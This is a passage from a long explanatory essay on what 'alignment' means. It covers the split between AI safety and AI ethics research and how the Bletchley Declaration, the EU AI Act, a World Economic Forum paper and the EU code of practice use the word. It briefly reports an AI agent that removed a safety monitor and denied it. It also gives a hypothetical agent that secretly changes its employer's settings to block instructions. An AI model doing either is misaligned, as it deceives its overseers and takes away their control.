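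Some critics think RLHF has made matters worse by hiding bad behaviour and making AI more profitable. One commenter on Christiano's essay estimated that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. He also pointed out that researchers can still train models without RLHF to study what it might hide. But he agreed that improving RLHF is not automatically alignment research, and wanted people to "reject a vague association" between progress in RLHF and progress in alignment.

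OpenAI accepts much of the objection about goals. It wrote in March 2026 that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, and that its current techniques are not a complete solution. The October version of the Model Spec warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and requires models to support oversight, correction and shutdown. These are better instructions than "please the rater", but OpenAI still has to train models to follow them, and it says its models do not yet fully do so. A week before the new version came out, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

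## Whether the communities worked together, and how far vocabulary mattered

By 2022, AI companies were using "alignment" to cover both communities' concerns, but most researchers still wrote papers with people from their own group. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this separation in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* by tracing who co-wrote papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025.

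These studies call the groups "AI safety" and "AI ethics", as do most writers on the subject. AI safety includes the catastrophic-risk community and people who try to make current systems more reliable. AI ethics, in these studies, mostly means fairness research.

### Who wrote papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "power-seeking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "informed consent". A language model then removed papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list, and mixed if they came from both. By this measure, 44.6% of the papers were pure safety, 45.9% were pure ethics and 9.5% were mixed.

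They labeled authors in the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined people from the same group.

Roytburg and Miller also measured how closely authors were connected, counting each co-authorship as one step. Chains of five steps or fewer linked 16.9% of the pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. If the safety and ethics labels had been random, the figure would have been 21.5%. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the groups. Roytburg and Miller concluded that the divide is built into the structure of the field and that contact across it depends on a few people.

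### How strong the evidence is

The 83.1% is hard to interpret because 51.0% of the authors in the network were mixed. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety authors' links and 68.2% of ethics authors' links stayed within the group. For every 100 links between the groups, that means about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. Those 491 links are 83.1% of the total of 591, so the calculation has no separate category for links to mixed authors. The researchers must have either dropped the mixed authors or assigned each one to safety or ethics, and they do not say which.

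Dropping the mixed authors would remove the people most likely to have worked with both groups. However, authors could easily be labelled mixed by mistake. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency" and "copyright", so a single stray word could get a safety researcher labelled mixed. The share of people who work in both fields is probably well below 51%.

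The preference for one's own group does seem to be real. Random pairing between two groups of similar size would keep about half of the links within a group, far less than 83.1%. But there is no comparison with other fields, and a low rate of collaboration doesn't necessarily mean a schism. Robotics researchers, for example, presumably write few papers with translation researchers.

The finding about the best-connected authors is much weaker. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels but left the network unchanged, the top 1% of authors still lay on 52.9% of the paths. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people have a great many co-authors, whichever field they are in.

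Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection is fragile, because the top 1%'s share of paths fell to zero when they removed the 100 authors with the most links. But the top 1% of 4,564 authors is only about 46 people, so this drop is expected, and it also occurred in both of their randomised networks. The top 5%'s share fell from 88.1% to 50.8% after they removed 200 authors. With shuffled labels, it fell slightly further, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

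The distances between authors are mixed evidence too. The table shows the percentage of author pairs linked by a chain of co-authors within a given number of steps.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The two groups seldom work together directly, but they are connected indirectly. Cross-group pairs of authors are the least likely to be connected within three steps. Within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to be connected to a given safety author than to another ethics author. By seven steps, the gap between cross-group pairs and the average for same-group pairs is no longer statistically significant.

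The study also leaves out many of the people this history is about. Standards writers publish through committees, so a conference database contains little of their work. Only one of the 102 ethics keywords is "value-sensitive design". Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints and forum posts, where many catastrophic-risk researchers publish. Those researchers may be the most separate, in which case the gap is wider than the study found. The data begin in 2020, six years after MIRI adopted "aligned", so they can't show whether the groups separated after that or had always been separate.

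OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, quotes a commentary that rejects the word "schism" because it implies that the communities were once united, which the commentary denies. The history before 2014 supports this view, since the communities already had mostly separate institutions.

More basically, the study cannot show whether vocabulary keeps the groups apart. Roytburg and Miller sorted people by the words in their papers' titles and abstracts, so the groups differ in vocabulary by construction.

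### A dispute about priorities

In November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently joined OpenAI for a year to work on safety, gave a talk about the field. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts that Aaronson admitted he had thought, only months earlier, that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

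The hostility was at least six years old by then. In 2016 Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, wrote in the New York Times that worrying about superintelligence was a distraction from the sexism and racism already being built into software. She complained that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. That October, Baum (2016) described AI experts as divided between people who wanted action now against a distant catastrophe and people who thought such fears premature. IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design* in December, so the argument began before the standards sense of "aligned" appeared in print under that title.

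In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum, who works at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, looked for the roots of the dispute and called the sides "presentists" and "futurists". Some futurists just want to build human-level AI. Others believe that every life counts equally, including future lives. Because far more people may live in the future than are alive today, they give priority to whatever could change humanity's long-term course. By that standard, racial bias in criminal sentencing may matter little, since its effects might not last. Baum found it ironic that a principle of equality could lead people to disregard racial bias.

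Many presentists were AI researchers with no particular interest in ethics. They thought speculation about the far future was unscientific and bad for the field's reputation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Baum proposed instead dividing people into those who develop AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society, which would put Crawford and Bostrom on the same side.

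Other writers also tried to narrow the gap. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), partly blamed the terms themselves, which they found conflated four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain they are, and how extreme. For example, a biased algorithm in use today could entrench inequality for generations. Researchers who classified every issue as either near-term or long-term were likely to neglect such a case.

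Prunkl and Whittlestone give an example of researchers talking past each other. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was close. Clearing up this misunderstanding did not settle the underlying disagreement, which Prunkl and Whittlestone think was about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

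### Money, venues and methods

Different priorities explain why the two communities argue, but funding also helps explain why they seldom meet. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, government agencies have shown limited interest in funding alignment research, so most safety organisations rely on donors who worry about advanced AI. Many of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI". Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

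In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how this community sustains itself, looking at online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, gets a job at a technology company and follows new research on the community's forums. She would never need to meet a fairness researcher during this career. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put a lot of money into the same network. His fund dissolved when his company went bankrupt later that year, but the community continued.

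Funding for safety research probably pushed the two communities further apart, but much of it arrived after the dispute had begun. Comparing the two fields' funding would also require figures for fairness research.

The groups publish in different places too. Fairness researchers have had two conferences of their own since 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected papers from both fields for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and had to gather many of the papers from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Transformer reports that many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong or as preprints because conferences take at least three months. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that researchers outside universities said they avoided conferences because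 they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write conference papers, and were too busy.

People who never attend the same events have few chances to start a paper together. Speed and habit are enough to explain safety researchers' choice of venue, regardless of what anyone means by "aligned". That choice has also reduced their contact with other technical fields, even language processing, which shares much more vocabulary with AI safety than either field does with IEEE. Transformer reports complaints from language-processing researchers that newcomers from AI safety reinvent existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues.

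Differences in method are another obstacle to collaboration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers more often discussed injustice, facial recognition and ways to involve the public in design, while the safety papers more often discussed reinforcement learning, adversarial attacks and the internal workings of models. A specialist in one set of methods may have little to contribute to a paper that uses the other. Roytburg and Miller add that engineers complain about ethics research because they cannot tell from a call for "justice" what to change in a model.

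The groups also disagree about evidence. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask whether the failures of today's systems show on a small scale how hard value alignment will be, or whether that reads too much into the evidence. People who define "value alignment" the same way could still disagree on this question.

### What vocabulary could explain

The two communities had little to do with each other before 2014, and they shared IEEE's committees in 2016, just as they were giving "aligned" different meanings. This suggests that the difference in meaning did not drive them apart, since they would then have been expected to work together more before 2014 than afterwards.

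If the vocabulary had been a major obstacle, one would also expect critics to complain about it, but Crawford complained about attention and money. A few people did object to the vocabulary, including the ethics scholar who wrote about the 2017 conference on beneficial AI. But the scholar had attended the conference, and the confusion did not prevent the conversation.

In the first version of their paper, Roytburg and Miller came close to blaming the word "alignment" for the communities' isolation. They wrote in the abstract that the communities disagree about what alignment means, and that "as a result" their efforts had developed in relative isolation. In the abstract of the version published in 2026, they dropped this claim and attributed the isolation to methods, institutions and intellectual origins. They may have made the change only to save space, but the later wording fits their evidence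 better. In both versions they conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

Vocabulary could still do harm less directly. For example, someone who searches for "alignment" may miss work on value-sensitive design. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that researchers in one field can "rediscover" a concept from the other without citing it. They found at least seven kinds of risk that both fields study, often under different names or for different reasons. For instance, fairness researchers want a rejected loan applicant to get an explanation she can act on, while safety researchers want to understand a model's internal workings so that they can monitor and control it. A method that reveals why a model reached a decision might help with both, but only if both groups know about it.

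A word can also come to name one group's share of the work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "compartmentalised coexistence" for an arrangement in which groups attend the same meetings without discussing their differences. Their example is "you handle fairness, we handle alignment". IEEE's 2016 document, with its separate chapters, was an arrangement of this kind. Once people divide the work like this, nobody has the job of asking whether an aligned system is also fair.

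The label "safety" may have mattered more than "alignment". In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the simplest definition of safety research, which is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include most fairness research, but they argue that it conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson had raised a related objection in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?", arguing that a purely technical agenda for safety was inadequate. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew on a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to argue that safety research is much broader than existential risk. They cite work on the safety of aircraft and medicines, where "safety" does not mean preventing human extinction.

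The language of the two fields may now be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh converted each paper's title and abstract into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how close the two fields were each year. The fields grew closer, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. This could be partly because researchers increasingly write with AI tools, which make everyone's prose more alike. If vocabulary were a major barrier, joint papers should have become more common as the language converged. Roytburg and Miller do not report co-authorship year by year, so their results can't show whether this happened.

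Circumstantial evidence suggests that vocabulary was a minor cause. Disagreement about priorities best explains the hostility, while separate venues, funding and methods better explain the shortage of joint papers. These causes reinforce one another. For example, a donor who prioritizes extinction risk funds researchers who share that priority, and they publish where their colleagues will read them.

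### Joint work without a shared theory

Stix and Maas thought the groups could cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without having to agree on why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is one of their examples. In AI, two people could support the same rule that researchers be careful about publishing powerful models, one because criminals could use the models against vulnerable people, and the other because they fear what will happen once much more advanced systems are openly available.

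Their best example of existing cooperation is the campaign to regulate military AI. Activists, lawyers and organisations with both near-term and long-term concerns, including the Future of Life Institute, had already worked on it for years. Some feared that autonomous weapons would kill civilians, and others saw the weapons as a step towards losing control of AI, but they did not have to agree about superintelligence to work together.

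Stix and Maas also warned that people who make such agreements may later discover that they agreed on less than they thought, or may stop discussing their differences too early and miss a better policy. They thought the worst outcome was agreement on a vague principle instead of a policy. The Asilomar principle on value alignment comes close to this. A rule that requires a particular test before release commits both communities to that test, even if they never define "aligned" in the same way.

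Technical research has also connected the two communities. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that IEEE's superintelligence committee cited, discussed accidents that near-term systems might cause, such as harmful side effects. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that people from both factions had praised it, though he may not be a neutral judge of his own paper's reception. Writing from the catastrophic-risk side, Critch and Krueger said in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that many principles for preventing extinction have present-day counterparts in safety and ethics that could lead to collaborations.

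Some joint work would not appear in a study of conference papers. The International AI Safety Report of January 2025 lists Russell as an author alongside Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan and Alondra Nelson, who are known for work on the present harms and social effects of AI. Roytburg and Miller cite the report as an example of the divide because they think it largely neglects bias and fairness. Even if they are right, people from both groups were willing to put their names to the same document, though the author list does not show how closely they worked together.

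### An association for both groups

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both groups' labels in its name, but not "aligned". It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, when Russell was the association's president. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as evidence that people are already trying to bridge the divide. According to Roytburg and Miller, who presented their study at the second conference in 2026, the association's mission statement combines the language of safety, ethics and alignment.

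Roytburg and Miller also noticed that the association's call for papers still sorted safety and ethics into separate tracks, so a fairness researcher could attend and speak only to other fairness researchers. They want the association to create joint tracks in which technical researchers and social scientists have to write together, with reviewers from both fields judging the results. They also propose tests that both groups would use. A model might have to resist attempts to trick it into breaking its rules and also treat different groups of people fairly, which would force researchers to deal with any conflict between the two aims.

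Joint tracks would directly address the problem of venues, and reviewers from both fields might help with differences in method. Neither would change what donors fund or whether people consider extinction or discrimination more urgent. Roytburg and Miller's data end in 2025, the year of the first conference, so they cannot show whether the association has led to more joint papers.

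## What laws, standards and summit declarations mean by alignment

Since 2023, "alignment" has had at least four meanings in laws, declarations and policy papers: agreement of AI models with human intent, agreement of AI systems with human values, a stage of training, and consistency between rules. How much each use matters depends on the legal force of the passage it appears in, because some passages create duties for companies and others only explain or recommend.

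### Principles and management standards, 2019 to 2023

Governments first approached AI mainly through ethics. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators around the world mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles the next month. UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021.

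In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, both for organisations. The World Economic Forum's *AI Value Alignment* (2024) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 sets criteria for an AI management system, the way a company organises and improves its AI work. It recommends the standard as one way to make an organisation take values seriously. It also describes the OECD principles as based on human rights and democratic values.

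These texts are closer to the standards sense of alignment, whatever words they use, because they hold systems and organisations to shared principles or sound procedures. An auditor who finds that a company has a good management system learns something about the company but much less about any particular model's goals. IEEE 7000 has a similar limit, although it does require a company to trace each product's features back to values.

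### The Bletchley Declaration

In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Saudi Arabia, agreed on a declaration. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) is mainly about "frontier" AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It warns that such models could cause serious harm through deliberate misuse or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

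This sentence uses "alignment" in the goal sense, meaning that a highly capable model should match what people intend. It also separates alignment from misuse. A model that helps a criminal design a computer virus is doing what its user wants, so the problem is the user's intention. Christiano's definition of intent alignment also separates the two.

The declaration does not specify whose intent counts. "Human intent" could refer to the intent of a model's developer, the company that deploys it or the person using it, and they may all want different things. The declaration says that developers of frontier AI have a strong responsibility to ensure safety through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures", but it does not name a test for alignment.

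An earlier paragraph of the declaration lists human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy as issues that governments need to address. The governments called all of them critically important but did not describe them as matters of alignment. The declaration separates each community's concerns, as IEEE's 2016 document did by chapter, but unlike that document, it uses "alignment" for only one community's concerns.

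People worried about catastrophe recognised the phrase as theirs. *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, highlighted both the phrase and the warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The post graded the wording "maybe B+" and noted that the governments had not gone as far as mentioning an AI takeover or human extinction.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024. The Act is binding law, unlike the guidelines that came before it. It begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs in which the legislators explain their reasons, and then sets out the rules in articles and annexes.

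In the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, Recital 110 repeats fifteen consecutive words from the Bletchley declaration, starting with "from potential intentional misuse" and ending with "alignment with human intent". The legislators attributed the concern to "international approaches" without naming Bletchley. The declaration is almost certainly the source, because the match is too long to be a coincidence and the EU had endorsed the declaration seven months before it adopted the Act.

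The phrase is one item in a list of risks from general-purpose AI models that also includes chemical and biological weapons. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the list also covers harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. The legislators therefore treated alignment with human intent and respect for people's rights as separate concerns, as the governments at Bletchley had.

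The Act's stated purpose is to promote "human centric and trustworthy" AI in accordance with Union values, while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights (European Union, 2024, Recital 1). Under Recital 73, designers of high-risk systems, a legal category for uses that could seriously affect people's safety or rights, should make it possible for people to oversee these systems, ensure that they are used as intended and deal with their effects throughout their life. A standards writer would recognise these measures as part of an aligned design, and a catastrophic-risk researcher would recognise the need for human control.

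Scholars have also used "alignment" more broadly than the legislators did. *Using AI Alignment Theory to understand the potential pitfalls of regulatory frameworks* (2024) applies ideas from alignment research to the Act. It counts a failure to meet either ethical or operational objectives as misalignment, and by that definition most of the Act is about alignment. The consequences it considers range from inefficiency to catastrophe.

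*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a later amendment of the Act, explains that recitals do not bind anyone on their own, but that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. Article 55, which contains the binding duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, does not use the word "alignment". It requires providers to evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

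The Act defines a systemic risk as one that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they could harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A provider therefore has to assess the harm a model could do. A trivial failure to follow a user's intent, such as writing a poem in the wrong metre, creates no duty under Article 55.

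The word does appear in *Annex XI* (2024), a binding list of the technical documents that providers have to prepare. Where applicable, providers of models with systemic risk have to describe in detail their measures for "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, so "alignment" here is something a company does to a model, such as RLHF. Language-model companies had made this usage common by 2022.

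The annex does not specify what the model should be aligned with. A company could report that it trained its model on 50 contractors' rankings of 100,000 answers. That would describe an alignment method, but not whose values the contractors represented or whether the training worked. The annex also covers the design of the training process, so the company may have to disclose which objectives it chose and why. A regulator could learn a lot from such a description, but would still need the Article 55 evaluations to find out how the model behaves.

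In July 2026, the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which are closer to the standards sense of alignment. The amendment is *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### The World Economic Forum's "AI Value Alignment"

Four months after the EU adopted the Act, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, published *AI Value Alignment*. The paper has no legal force, but it is the fullest later statement of what alignment means in engineering ethics standards. It came from a council of AI specialists, several of whom had worked on *Ethically Aligned Design*. Virginia Dignum co-chaired the council, and its members included Francesca Rossi, Kay Firth-Butterfield and people from Google and the AI company Cohere.

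The World Economic Forum defines value alignment as making sure an AI system's behaviour, decisions and outcomes are consistent with human values, ethical principles, social norms and fundamental rights. It adds that value alignment is "fundamentally about human accountability". The people who build and deploy a system remain responsible for its effects even if it becomes more intelligent than they are.

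The process has to be "explicit and auditable", so developers document each step as they translate values into norms, build the norms into the system and verify that the system follows them. This is close to van de Poel's hierarchy of values, norms and requirements, but adds a step for checking the result. The paper cites value-sensitive design and Delft's work on design for values.

It works through three examples:

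| System | Value | Norm | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Patient autonomy | Respect patients' choices of treatment | Tools that take account of what patients want and let families take part where that is customary | Surveys of patients' satisfaction, and a measure of how well the system supports local ways of deciding |
| Credit scoring | Fairness | Do not discriminate | Training data from varied groups, with audits for bias | Continued analysis of the audits and fairness measures |
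| Self-driving car | Safety | Prevent accidents | Rigorous tests, backup systems and live monitoring | Reviews of safety incidents, and the share of time the system is working |

The checks are the weakest part. A patient can be satisfied with an assistant that has steered her towards a cheaper treatment, so a satisfaction survey is poor evidence of autonomy. The share of time a car's software is working measures reliability, but a car whose software runs without interruption can still hit a cyclist. The reviews of safety incidents are much more relevant to the norm, although they come after an accident.

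For credit scoring, the World Economic Forum suggests the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's approval rate by another's. If a bank approves 45% of applicants from one group and 60% from another, the ratio is 0.75. An auditor can easily calculate this but still needs to know whether 0.75 is acceptable. The Forum raises this problem and concludes that society has to agree on a threshold, but doesn't propose one. It also leaves the choice of fairness measure to consultation, because the right measure depends on the decision the system makes.

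The paper is not entirely consistent about what a value is. Its introduction separates human values, such as justice and privacy, from operational attributes, such as robustness and transparency, and says other guidelines blur the two. Later it calls transparency a human value that developers should identify and build in, so a company following the paper could reasonably put transparency in either group.

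Conflicts between values are a more serious problem. The World Economic Forum wants AI systems to respect universal human values, with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the highest aspiration, and to obey the laws of each country where they operate. One of its examples is Thailand, where by law an AI system must not produce content that defames, insults or threatens the monarch. Someone who considers political criticism part of free expression would see a conflict between this law and universal values. The Forum's paper ranks social norms below both universal values and national law, but gives no rule for cases where those two disagree.

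It includes several ideas from research on alignment in the goal sense. Its tools for value alignment include RLHF and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. It cites Ouyang and colleagues' paper on InstructGPT and lists the Asilomar principles as a resource. Here these techniques are steps in a larger process that people direct and audit, whereas many machine-learning researchers use "alignment" to mean the technique itself and regard consultation as a separate activity.

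The paper also describes a "glass box" method, which turns moral values into explicit norms that limit a system's inputs and outputs, so an observer can monitor whether it complies. This works even when nobody understands the system's internal workings. But catastrophic-risk researchers would object that good behaviour is weak evidence of a system's goals.

The paper deals with extreme cases through "red lines", limits that an AI system must never cross. One might forbid a system to make decisions without human oversight if they could harm people. Live monitoring would alert staff to a breach so that they could step in immediately. Such monitoring is reasonable for a credit-scoring program, but Wiener pointed out in 1960 that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone can intervene. A capable system might also hide the breach, and the paper does not discuss how to detect that.

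The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out three months later. The report reviews the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI for governments, whereas the World Economic Forum gives organisations a process to follow. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and also helped to write the EU's next text on alignment.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires providers of advanced models to assess systemic risks but gives few details. The European Commission therefore appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act. The code's chapter on safety and security came out in July 2025, and the experts expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) called the chapter the clearest account so far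 of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models.

The drafts show the experts changing their minds about alignment. They began with "misalignment with human intent and/or values" as one item in a list of tendencies that could make a model dangerous. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, has "Misalignment with human intent and values", still as a single item. The final *Safety & Security Chapter* has two:

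- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values, with disregard for fundamental rights as an example

Official texts rarely make this separation explicit. If an employer tells an AI agent to reject every job applicant over 50 and the agent does so, it matches the employer's intent but disregards the applicants' right not to suffer discrimination. If the agent instead refuses and secretly changes the employer's settings so that nobody can give the instruction again, it protects the applicants but acts against the employer's intent. The second draft's wording could have left a company unsure whether a model had to fail in both ways to count as misaligned. Under the final wording, either failure alone can be a source of risk.

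The two items do not correspond exactly to the two communities' meanings. Both describe a model's tendencies but differ in what the model should match. In the standards sense, alignment also depends on how people designed the system and what they can prove about it. The code covers this elsewhere by requiring companies to record their decisions, report to the EU's AI Office and keep technical documents for at least ten years.

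The chapter's glossary defines "deception" and even "including", but neither kind of misalignment. It is unclear whether "human intent" means the developer's intent, the employer's or somebody else's. The chapter mentions fundamental rights only as an example of human values. The experts' statement on the final text covers funding, staff and future updates, but does not explain why they split the item.

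Another appendix of the code combines intent and values. It lists loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and gives "misalignment with human intent or values" as one possible cause. METR's example document for developers, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), copies this combined wording, so companies that start from it may never notice that the code separates intent from values elsewhere.

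Companies that sign the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Misalignment with intent is an obvious cause of loss of control. Misalignment with values can also cause it, but the agent that rejected older applicants remained under its employer's control.

That kind of harm falls under risks to fundamental rights, which companies have to consider when they look for further systemic risks. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market and can spread widely. A company could argue that discrimination in hiring fails the first condition, since much simpler programs can discriminate too.

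The second draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every company had to assess. The third draft, from March 2025, removed it. CDT objected that the Act explicitly mentions discrimination and privacy. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to the European Commission, a group of organisations protested that the experts had moved risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of voluntary measures. The final version kept discrimination off the compulsory list. The experts thus gave misalignment with human values its own entry but left companies more freedom to decide whether to assess discrimination, one of its main harms.

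The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also uses "alignment" to describe the code itself. Its first drafting principle is "Alignment with EU Principles and Values", which means that the rules will be in line with EU law, and its second is alignment with the AI Act and international approaches. On the next page, "misalignment" means an unintended risk from a model. Few readers would confuse the two uses, because the context makes clear whether the word refers to a rule or a model.

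The experts applied a lesson from alignment research to their own writing. A company can follow the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose, much as an AI system can pursue a badly chosen objective and defeat the purpose behind it. So the experts wanted measures that were "robust against misspecification" and avoided unnecessary proxies, and they expected the AI Office to watch for measures that companies could get around.

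### What the ambiguity changed

The main texts since 2023 compare as follows:

| Text | What is aligned | With what | How anyone checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Highly capable models | Human intent | Testing and evaluation, in general terms |
| AI Act, recital 110, 2024 | General-purpose models | Human intent | Not specified in the phrase |
| AI Act, Annex XI, 2024 | A model, through further training | Not specified | A written description by the company |
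| World Economic Forum, 2024 | AI systems and their outcomes | Human values, norms and rights | Documented steps, tests and audits |
| Code of practice, 2025 | A model's tendencies | Human intent and, separately, human values | Model evaluations, monitoring and reports to the AI Office |

Vague wording may have helped governments agree at Bletchley. China, Saudi Arabia and the United States have very different views on free speech, for example, so a declaration that AI should be aligned with human values could have raised the question of whose values. All three could accept that a machine should do what people intend. But there is no direct evidence that the ambiguity made agreement easier. The declaration does not record what wording the negotiators rejected, and they were willing to include human rights and fairness in a separate paragraph.

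The code of practice is better evidence, because its successive drafts survive, and it suggests the opposite. The experts received 354 responses to their first draft and 336 to their second, and they made the wording on misalignment more precise as they revised it. They were able to finish the text without keeping the vague version. However, we can learn little from the case about negotiations between governments, because the experts did not need every participant's consent. The organisations that protested in March 2025 were arguing about which harms companies would have to assess, a dispute that even a perfect definition of alignment would not have settled.

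The ambiguity left some duties unclear. Annex XI obliges companies to describe "alignment" without saying what a model should be aligned with, so two companies could submit very different descriptions and both appear to comply. Companies that sign the code must consider misalignment with human values and decide for themselves which values those are. The AI Office can reduce this uncertainty. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) tells companies to interpret the code in accordance with the office's guidance. The European Commission reports that the signatories have set up a taskforce, which the office chairs, to apply the code consistently.

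The ambiguity changed little for the most important duties. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks whether or not anyone calls them misalignment. If a model helped to attack a power grid, its provider could not avoid this duty by arguing that the model was aligned with the attacker's intent.

The Bletchley phrase still had some influence on what companies do. Samwald and colleagues cite recital 110 as part of the legal basis for identifying systemic risks, and the final code refers to the recital again when it introduces the four compulsory ones. The phrase gave the experts a legal reason to include loss of control, although they might have included it anyway, since the Act's definition of systemic risk already covers public safety. They turned the "control" half of the phrase into a compulsory risk and defined it by whether people can direct, modify or shut down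 a model, which a company can test without deciding what "alignment" means.

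## What the public was told and what it understood

Most people have never read an IEEE standard or an EU code of practice. If they have seen the word "alignment" at all, it was probably in a popular book, a magazine article or a company announcement.

### Christian's "The Alignment Problem"

In *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020), the science writer Brian Christian gave one name to both biased software and machines that pursue the wrong goal. His introduction, as quoted in a SuperSummary study guide, defines the problem as how to build models that reflect people's norms and values, understand what people mean and, most importantly, do what people want. The part about norms and values resembles the language of IEEE's values committee, while the rest is close to the goal sense.

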